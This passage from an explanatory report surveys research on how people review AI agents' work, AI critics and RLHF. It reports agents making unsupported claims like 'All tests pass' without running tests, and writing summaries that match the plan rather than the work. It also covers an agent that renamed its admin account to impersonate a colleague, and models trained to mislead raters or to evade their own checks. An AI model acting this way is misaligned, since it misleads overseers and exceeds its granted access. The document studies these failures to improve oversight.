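For the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter displays by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions, and another was a paragraph of text with links to screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were right, and they always had access to the full record.

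| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

These percentages represent 9, 12 and 15 wrong answers out of 23. Each display had its own set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Eight of the twelve participants had already taken part in the first study.

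The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process had looked reasonable or logical. The flowchart encouraged this because it showed the order of the agent's actions but not how the agent had carried them out. In the Leeds example, it would list four steps: find the bills, select the Leeds account, add the amounts, compare with last year. A careful person would take the same steps, and the flowchart doesn't show that the agent made an error in the second one.

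But some participants felt lost with the list of requirements, which didn't show the process, and went back to the full record twice as often as with the flowchart. Going back to the record partly explains why reviews took longer with the list, and it may have helped participants find errors.

### More confidence, the same number of errors found

The third study tested a new display that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

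Accuracy was 72.9 percent with the ordinary display and 77.1 percent with the new one. That is 35 and 37 correct judgments out of 48. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each kind of judgment make it possible to work out where the two extra ones came from:

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
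| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when rightly accepting (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when wrongly accepting (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found the same number of wrong answers with the new display as without it, but somewhat faster. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

The effect on confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary display, people were about 1.4 points less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one. Their doubts were therefore somewhat informative, and a cautious organisation could have asked for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure. With the new display this difference disappeared. Each average for wrong acceptances comes from only 11 judgments, and the 95 percent interval for the increase in confidence reaches down to about zero,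 so the exact size of the increase is unreliable. But the direction matches the Stanford study, in which programmers with an AI assistant were more confident that their insecure code was secure.

The ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent claimed in its record to have met it, even if the claim was false. Readers who saw green ticks were therefore seeing the agent's own account in a tidier form. An automated version of the display might have the same problem unless something other than the agent checked each requirement.

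The study may have missed a benefit because many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves, which would reduce the difference between any two displays. Several also said they would not make that effort in everyday life, where a time-saving display might lead them to check answers they would otherwise accept unread.

### Reopening the pages the agent used

A trajectory is tedious to read partly because most of it has no bearing on the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 web-agent trajectories by hand. The agents took about 12 steps and visited about five pages per task, but only a quarter of the steps and 42 percent of the pages contained anything a person would need to trace or verify the answer. The rest included loading home pages, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

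Their tool, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the pages that matter. It then opens each as a live web page with the agent's search terms and filters in place, and highlights the relevant passages. In one example, a user wants the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent sorts correctly by price and applies the student filter, but it searches in Highland Park, a separate city. With HANSEL, the user can see the wrong location on the reopened page, correct it there and get the right list.

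Fourteen people each checked eight of the agent's answers, half of them wrong. They used the tool, HANSEL, for four answers, and for the other four they had the agent's response and links to its sources. The step-by-step record was available in both conditions. They had to submit the right answer, so recognising a wrong one was not enough.

| | Answer and source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when successful | 168 s | 130 s |
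| Right answer submitted, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Right answer submitted when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving is well established, but the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. People corrected 19 of the 28 wrong answers instead of 17. Confidence rose far more clearly, by 1.2 points, which is a lot for two extra corrections. But we can't tell from an average over all judgments whether people became too sure of their mistakes, as they seem to have done in the Magentic-UI study.

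In half of the successful checks with HANSEL, people did not search the web independently, compared with about 5 percent of the successful checks without it. This saves time if HANSEL has picked the right pages, but it sometimes leaves out one that matters. In a separate test, it found 86 percent of the pages that human readers considered relevant. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, the same habit that made the flowchart risky.

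However, a lack of pages can be a useful warning. One agent had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest a museum in Philadelphia and answered from the model's general knowledge. HANSEL would have no page to open for that answer, so the user could see immediately that nothing supported it.

### A chart of the steps

Better displays can increase accuracy when people know what they are looking for. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, gave 20 people ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from coding agents' trajectories. Participants saw an ordinary text log for half of the questions and VibeTrace for the other half. VibeTrace draws the steps as a connected chart and colours failed ones red. Participants answered 95 percent of the questions correctly with VibeTrace, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76 percent correctly with the log, taking 100 seconds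 per question.

The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. A user who returns to a finished task has no such question to guide the search, and the trajectory may be much longer than an excerpt. The colours also mark only steps that visibly failed, so none would be red in the Leeds example, where every step worked.

### Contrary evidence that agents ignored

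The Hull address in step 5 is typical of failed runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs, most of them from the collection that the three experts had labelled. In 68 runs, or 72 percent, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the failure occurred. The agents responded to it as follows:

| What happened to the contrary evidence | Runs |
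|---|---|
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| An agent received it and never mentioned it | 41 |
| No agent received it | 1 |

In 60 of the 68 runs (88 percent), agents had the evidence but did not act on it. These 60 runs were about 63 percent of the failed runs. In one of them, an agent responsible for checking noted that some distances to gyms were only "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

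A person reading only these records could therefore often have found a reason to doubt the answer. In the other 28 percent of failed runs, the reader would have needed a different clue, such as a claim with no source. Such claims are also fairly common, since in about a quarter of all failed runs the original error was a fact, result or check that the agent had made up.

Nobody tested whether human readers would notice any of this. Anthropic's Claude did the annotation, with instructions to look for contrary evidence in runs that had already failed. The importance of a Hull address is much easier to recognise when one knows that the answer is wrong. The study also left out successful runs, which may contain many apparent contradictions that turned out not to matter. If they do, a reader who stopped at each one would raise many false alarms. So the 72 percent describes what was in the records,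 and a reader could catch a far smaller share.

No person checked a sample of Claude's labels either, but Wang and colleagues compared the step where Claude placed the original error with the step experts had marked as decisive. The two were at most one step apart in 59 percent of 88 runs, and in most of the others Claude chose an earlier step. Most of the runs came from systems built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current agents may well use contrary evidence more often.

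The distances resemble those in Zhao and colleagues' study. The typical error entered about a fifth of the way through a run, and the wrong output appeared another two-thirds of the run later. Wang and colleagues use a run from another collection as an illustration. In it, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who read only the end of this record would think that a colleague was slow to answer, and would not learn that the agent had renamed its account and never changed it back.

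Sometimes the trajectory does not lead to the final answer. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A text search found these cases, so they don't depend on Claude's judgment. A reviewer who carefully assessed the agents' reasoning in such a run would be assessing reasoning that had not produced the answer.

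### What agents leave out of their own summaries

Many users never read the agent's trajectory. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites earlier interviews in which 17 developers described overseeing agents through spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review. The agent's closing message is often the main thing they read.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these messages with what the agents had done in 5,851 real coding sessions, which contain 355,942 actions. The typical session had 59 actions and a closing report with four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4 percent of the session's actions. A language model given only the report scored 0.20 at reconstructing the kinds of action taken, where 1 is a perfect match.

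These figures show how little of the work a reader of the summary can assess, although omissions are not in themselves a defect, since a summary is supposed to be short. Reports were almost equally incomplete whether or not the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (the difference was only 1.6 percentage points), so a reader can't treat an incomplete report as a sign that the session went badly.

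Some reports also contained claims that the log did not support. One stated "All tests pass" after a session in which the agent had searched test files but never run a test. Another stated that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared server, but the log contained no such command. Both claims are about outcomes, which are what a busy reader most wants to know.

Nobody knows how common such claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim that simple rules could not settle, and a human coder then checked 99 of its verdicts. The model found support for 66 of those claims and the coder for only 36, and their agreement was barely better than chance. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the overall rate. The 99 checked claims can't provide a reliable rate either, because the researchers selected them to cover the model's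 different verdicts, not to represent all claims.

### Reports that resemble the plan

In the same sessions, agents abandoned an average of 27.7 percent of the steps they had announced. Developers were no more likely to correct the code afterwards when an agent had strayed further from its plan, so these departures were not a sign of poor work. An agent that finds a simpler solution while reading the code should change course. But someone who approved a plan in advance can't assume that the agent carried it out.

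Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether a report resembles the plan more than the work. They sorted everything into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and measured how much of the report's sequence also appears, in the same order, in the plan and in the log:

index = (share of the report found in the plan) − (share of the report found in the log).

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but does not run the tests, then reports that it did all three. The whole report matches the plan and two-thirds of it matches the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive value means the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the log.

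The median index was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). Part of this correlation may come from how the index is calculated, because a type of action that appears in the plan and the report but not in the log raises both the index and the measured departure from the plan. The correlation remained after the researchers accounted for the length of the three records, but this would not remove the overlap completely. The index is also very coarse because a typical report contains only four claims.

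If the pattern is real, it is a problem for anyone who approves a plan at the start and reads a summary at the end, because the two will tend to agree most when the agent has done something else in between. In the example, the plan and the report both list the tests, and a reader would have to check the log to learn that the agent never ran them.

### A summary compared with a risk score

An agent's summary and a hotline's risk score both reduce a large record to something a person can read in seconds. Either can mislead a reviewer who does not look at the record behind it. But the agent summarizes its own work, while the score comes from a fixed formula and not from the family. A hotline worker would be in a similar position to the agent's reviewer if the parents under investigation wrote the only summary of their case.

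An agent's summary can mislead a reviewer even without any deception. An agent that has mistaken the Hull account for the Leeds account will repeat the mistake in its summary. Allegheny County's hotline workers, by contrast, could check a wrong risk score against a case file that did not contain the error.

A score also has a track record, because a county can count what later happened to children with the same score. The sentence "All tests pass" has no track record unless somebody collects one, for example by counting how often an agent writes it after a session in which it ran no tests.

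Unlike the risk score, the agent's summary makes many claims that a reviewer can check immediately. A developer can search the log for a test command in a few seconds. The log can be used to check the summary provided the reviewer relies on the recorded commands, the test results and the contents of the shopping cart, which come from other software. The agent's comments in the log are its own account, just as the summary is.

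Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software could do part of this work by marking every claimed outcome that no logged action verified. It would flag "All tests pass" in the session without a test run, but not the Leeds answer, because the agent did check the total twice. Somebody would still have to read the address on the bill to catch that error.

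## Output trained to win approval, and AI critics that help the reviewer

An agent that mistakes one electricity account for another does so by accident, but training can make such mistakes harder to notice, even in short output. Companies adjust language models according to how people rate their answers, so a model can learn to write more convincing answers without being right more often. Developers fit a conventional risk model, such as Allegheny County's, to recorded outcomes, and nobody adjusted that tool according to how readily hotline workers accepted its scores.

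The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose which of two responses to the same request they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts what raters will like, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. The language model picks up the raters' weaknesses along with their judgment. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of style in research papers, raters and reward models favour long answers, lists, bold text and agreement with the user's views.

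Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 90 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is then 65 percent. Training could raise it to 77.5 percent by making three-quarters of the answers correct. It could also raise it to 77.5 percent without making any more answers correct, by making the wrong ones convincing enough that raters approve 65 percent of them. A developer who looks only at the approval rate can't tell which has happened.

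### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. They call their work the first systematic study of the problem. They compared each of two small models before and after RLHF. One chose between two answers to questions about stories and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithm puzzles.

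For the stories, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but it was too long to read in that time. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The table shows how often they approved wrong output, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

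| Task | False approvals before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model built from general chat ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct output barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort does not explain the rise in approval.

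The way the researchers rewarded the model helps explain the programming result. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. As a simple stand-in for those checks, the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest official tests. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas its wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. In one pair of wrong programs, the newer one passed only 26.8 percent of the official tests and the older one 58.3 percent, yet only the newer one passed every test the evaluator tried. The newer programs were also harder to read, so the students relied more on testing.

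People also became more confident in their mistakes. After the model was trained, they more often accepted a wrong answer about a story with 100 percent confidence. For programs, the increase was mainly at 75 percent confidence. These figures don't measure calibration properly, because the payment scheme for programs deliberately discouraged people from answering "50 percent".

### The missing stories

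Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, re-examined the experiment's code and found that, in the story task, the training software cut each story off after a few hundred words. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the language model usually had no way to learn the right answer. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded good.

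Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they used the newer model but shortened the stories again, it learned little, although its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they retrained a model in only one of the three set-ups.

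They found a milder version of the problem in the programming task. The software cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect in that task.

Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, that popular training software often cuts inputs short, and that withholding the story imitated real raters, who have no time to check a long text. This doesn't show that the experiment used standard training, since a developer who noticed such cuts would normally fix them. The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to what RLHF usually does.

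But people did approve those wrong answers, and the experiment still shows what can happen when raters cannot see what makes an answer right. A fault in the set-up caused that problem with the short story, but someone who has ten minutes to rate a 2,000-line program faces it even without such a fault.

### Evidence from later models

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared what models claimed about a feature with what the researchers had told them about it. After RLHF, the models made more positive claims, and unjustified ones increased most when the truth was unknown, which is when a reader would most need an honest "I don't know".

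The problem has also appeared in a commercial product. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become flattering and unreliable, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading models in practice, and doubt only that the 2024 experiment shows how often training on paid raters' feedback does so.

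The training signal for current coding models has partly changed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI relies on automated checks when it trains models to write code. A confident tone does not help a program pass a test. But Wen and colleagues' programming model also learned from tests, and it learned to pass the two easy ones it was given. Stronger tests make this harder. Business plans and research reports have few such tests, so their training presumably depends more on the opinion of a person or another model.

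Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on human evaluators with the leading models of late 2026. The incentive to be convincing is well established, but how much it raises false approvals of today's output is unknown.

### OpenAI's critics

If a model's mistakes have become hard for people to find, another model might help find them. In an early attempt at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments on faults in code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

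Contractors hid bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience with Python, then reviewed the code. They could run it and spent around 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than these reviewers did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT. When contractors compared reviews of code with naturally occurring errors, they preferred the model's review to the human one 63 percent of the time.

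McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a draft to edit. On code with errors that earlier raters had noticed, the three arrangements compared as follows:

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and quibbles |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractors with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

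The contractors often deleted comments but less often added any, which fits the result that they removed false alarms but did little to catch missed problems.

One of the paper's examples is the file function from the Stanford study. ChatGPT's code had the same mistake, and CriticGPT's comment flagged both symbolic links and similarly named directories. Someone who had never heard of the trick could read that comment and test it within minutes.

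CriticGPT also learned from human ratings, so it could have learned to write criticism that merely sounds perceptive. The planted bugs reduced this risk because a contractor who had just inserted a bug knew of at least one real fault and could see whether the critic had found it.

OpenAI also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critic's comments. In 24 percent of these cases, the person agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without the critic, the rating was that low only 6 percent of the time. This comparison is biased in the critic's favour, because the 24 percent covers only answers it had flagged, and its comments may have persuaded some people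 too easily. About three-quarters of the flags did not lead to a much lower rating.

False alarms were the main drawback. Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also invented more. The code was also short and included no multi-file projects, so these results describe earlier tools and don't indicate how well today's perform.

### What AI reviewers have caught since

An early commercial AI reviewer did badly at finding security holes. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested a preview version of Copilot's review feature on programs from seven collections, which together contained hundreds of known security holes. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling or style. It reviewed 1,011 of the 1,019 files in WebGoat, a program with deliberate security holes for training developers, and commented only on a single typing error.

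The test was harsh, since few people submit a thousand files at once, and the preview dates from early 2025. The feature was also inconsistent. On one program, it made no comments on the first review and seven when asked again, some of them relevant to security. A developer who took the first review as approval would have made an omission error.

A year later, Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, asked five models to review programs that the same models had written. Each program contained a flaw that a mathematical solver had proved, usually by finding an input that triggers it. In a typical case, a C program reserves memory for *n* whole numbers of four bytes each. If *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, the program needs 2³² + 4 bytes, but a 32-bit calculation drops the 2³² and leaves 4, so the program reserves space for one number and then writes more than a billion.

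| Model | Own flawed programs recognised |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 |
| Total | 70 of 89 (79%) |

Six conventional security scanners together had caught only two of 90 such programs, so the models' reviews added a great deal. The models could evidently recognise many of the flaws they had written, and often only needed to be asked to look.

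But every program in this test was flawed, so a model that called all code unsafe would have scored 89 out of 89. Suppose a reviewing model catches 79 percent of flawed programs but also flags 20 percent of safe ones. If one program in ten is flawed, then of 1,000 programs it correctly flags 79 and wrongly flags 180, so fewer than a third of its warnings are right. Blain and Noiseux did not test any safe code, so the real share could be much higher or lower. They also founded the company that makes the checking tool used in the study. The models tested are now old.

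OpenAI's later reviewer can search the whole codebase and run the code, which made it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues nevertheless chose to have it miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want it to report a finding only when this value is positive:

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

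Suppose missing a real bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15 minutes. The reviewer should then report anything with more than about a 27 percent chance of being real. If missing the bug would waste ten hours, the threshold drops to about 3 percent. Because the right threshold depends heavily on the stakes, a reviewer set up for ordinary code may not report a suspicion that a bank would want to know about.

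When this reviewer comments, developers change the code in 52.7 percent of cases. Trębacz and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the reviewer finds real problems, but the figure doesn't measure how many it misses. They also warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee.

Good measurements of the newest models are scarce. *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026) had GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 review each other's fixes for 12 old software problems. In 40 completed runs, the hidden test results were the same before and after review, with four passes and 36 failures. This is weak evidence against AI review because the reviewing model saw only an excerpt of the changes, could not run anything, and had a single turn. For nine of the 12 problems, the models received only the title of the original report, so both author and reviewer often had to guess what the fix should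 do. The 36 failures also come from repeated attempts at the same few problems.

### A verdict in place of the artifact

An AI reviewer changes what the engineer has to do. The engineer still has the 2,000-line pull request, but also gets four comments on it or a message that the AI found no problems. Like the hotline worker, the engineer now has a short machine output alongside a record too large to read in full.

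Some tools return to a single score. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a critic that, while an agent is still working, scores how likely the run is to succeed. A low score can stop the run or make the agent try again, which spares the reviewer from obvious failures. But the reviewer then sees mainly work that has passed the critic, so any remaining flaws are disproportionately ones the critic can't detect.

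The engineer can test an AI critic's comment about a particular line, such as a warning that a link leads outside the permitted directory. When the critic finds no problems, the engineer has no specific claim to test, and can't tell how often such reviews have been right unless the company keeps records.

The list also affects where people look. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of programs with planted problems, some alone and some starting from a review by GPT-4. When developers started from GPT-4's review, they kept 89 percent of the problems it reported and mostly concentrated on the places it had flagged, whereas those working alone commented on widely varying parts of the code. GPT-4's help increased the number of minor problems they reported but not the number of serious ones, and it made them neither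 faster nor more confident.

In a third condition, Tufano and colleagues gave developers a review, presented as AI-generated, that listed every planted problem. It did not save time, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. A better critic may therefore not make review quicker unless people stop checking its comments. But the programs had at most 528 lines, and a reliable list might save a lot of time on a change of many thousands of lines.

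A similar narrowing may occur outside programming. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but agreement among people who read the same critique should count for less than agreement among people who each read the paper.

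### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

How an AI assistant presents its work can make a large difference to a human reviewer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker had examined the same sentences. They focused on 280 sentences where its confidence was low, and showed different groups different parts of its work.

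| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |

When people saw the AI fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they accepted its mistakes. When they saw only the evidence, they did better where it was right and no worse where it was wrong. The most accurate method was to accept the AI's verdict when it was confident and give the other sentences, with the evidence, to several people. This was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone.

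The benefit disappeared in a later round, when the raters had more practice and did better without help. Showing them evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. A company that tests its display only once, on beginners, may therefore choose one that makes its experienced reviewers less accurate.

Stronger AI also leaves people less to contribute. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with over 420 people on tasks that included long texts, expert questions and spotting deception. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 percent of items. Choosing between their answers according to confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9 percent for the AI alone to 69.3 percent, because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong.

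Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the items where it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by about five points, which could be due to chance. The participants were not specialists, so an engineer reviewing familiar code may well add more.

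### When the critic shares the author's mistakes

Suppose an AI critic misses 20 percent of flaws and a person misses 30 percent. If their misses are independent, only 6 percent of flaws escape both. If the person misses everything the critic misses, 20 percent escape both, and the person catches no flaws beyond those the critic already caught.

Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts gives an idea of how correlated such errors can be. The testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the automatic classifier also blocked, or about 15 percent. They refused only six of the 116 that the classifier missed, or about 5 percent. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise as dangerous too.

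Showing engineers the critic's list first probably makes their errors more dependent on the critic's, as Tufano and colleagues' study of developers suggests. A team could instead have the engineer record an opinion before opening the list. In Douglas County, caseworkers who saw a risk score only after deciding mostly explained it away, but an engineer would find that harder to do with a comment that identifies a line of code and an input that breaks it.

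The same question arises about the critic and the model that wrote the code, which at OpenAI are the same underlying model. Using one model for both jobs can work well for lapses, where the model knew a rule but did not apply it. Many of the flaws in Blain and Noiseux's test seem to have been lapses. It works less well for misunderstandings, because a model that reads "clean up old branches" as permission to delete shared work may read it the same way when it reviews the deletion.

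OpenAI's own figures contain a hint of such a weakness. Developers acted on 46 percent of the reviewer's comments on code that OpenAI's agent had written without help, and on 53 percent of its comments on human code. The reviewer also found a larger share of the known problems in OpenAI's codebase when the code was human-written than when the agent had written it. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, and the flaws that remain in the agent's code may be subtler. They also watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks, but say they have no clean way to measure this. If a model deliberately hid a flaw, a second copy of that model would be a poor choice to review the code.

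Training can also make a model worse at spotting its own errors. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model flagged 67.8 percent of its own errors before training on preferred answers, and two trained versions flagged 44.7 and 46.3 percent. The trained versions were more accurate, so their remaining errors may have been harder to spot. Even so, a reviewer who relies on such a model to flag its errors would learn of a smaller share of them.

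Using another company's model as the critic should help, though perhaps less than hoped. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini for the same three office scripts. Of 17 types of flaw, nine appeared in code from all three models, and three appeared in code from only one. The study covers only nine scripts, and Claude Code reviewed them, so the count would omit any flaws that all four models miss. Claude Code also listed five findings for every script, the maximum allowed, so the total number of findings partly reflects that limit.

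A critic can also gain independence by using information that the author did not use, as the Allegheny workers did with the case file. OpenAI's reviewer improved when it could run the code and search the rest of the project. A critic from any company would miss the Hull address if it read only the agent's summary of the Leeds electricity bills.
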